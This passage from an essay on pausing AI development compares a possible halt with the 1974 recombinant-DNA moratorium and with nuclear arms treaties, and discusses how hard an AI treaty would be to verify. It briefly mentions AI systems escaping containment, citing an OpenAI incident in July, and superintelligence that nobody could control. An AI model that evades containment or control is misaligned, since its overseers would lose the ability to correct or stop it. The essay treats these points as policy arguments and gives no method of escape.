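That threshold is low for someone who puts the risk at 10%, but no delay could meet it for someone who puts the risk at 0.05%. Even at 10%, people would give up a year of benefits for no extra safety, or even for less safety, if researchers learned nothing during the delay, or if chipmakers kept improving their chips and companies jumped ahead as soon as it ended. Amodei asked the signatories of the 2023 letter what they would do with the time, and anyone proposing a halt now still has to answer that question.

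A halt on more powerful models would leave today's models in use. Hospitals and laboratories could keep finding uses for them, so the loss would be smaller than if AI disappeared.

### Recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons

Scientists have stopped dangerous research before. In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics might escape a laboratory. Biologists appear to have respected the moratorium, even though nobody had been hurt. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year.

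The moratorium is good evidence that experts can hold back over a danger that is still hypothetical. But it lasted only about seven months, in a small field that relied heavily on public money, so funders could easily enforce the rules that followed. There was hardly any biotechnology industry to object. Biologists could also make the work safer by using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. AI researchers have no equally reliable way to contain their systems, as OpenAI discovered in July.

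Nuclear arms control is a closer match for rivalry between states, and it shows that bitter enemies can limit a technology they both consider vital. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

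The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons only after building them. The test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima, and neither country ever gave up its arsenal. Limits imposed only after a superintelligence was built would not work if nobody could control it. Agreements can also fail. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Nuclear weapons also earn their owners no money, whereas a government that limited AI would give up economic growth as well as military strength.

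The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. An AI treaty might have a similar gap. Inspectors could probably find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but would have much more trouble detecting a few researchers working out how to train the same model with a tenth of the power.
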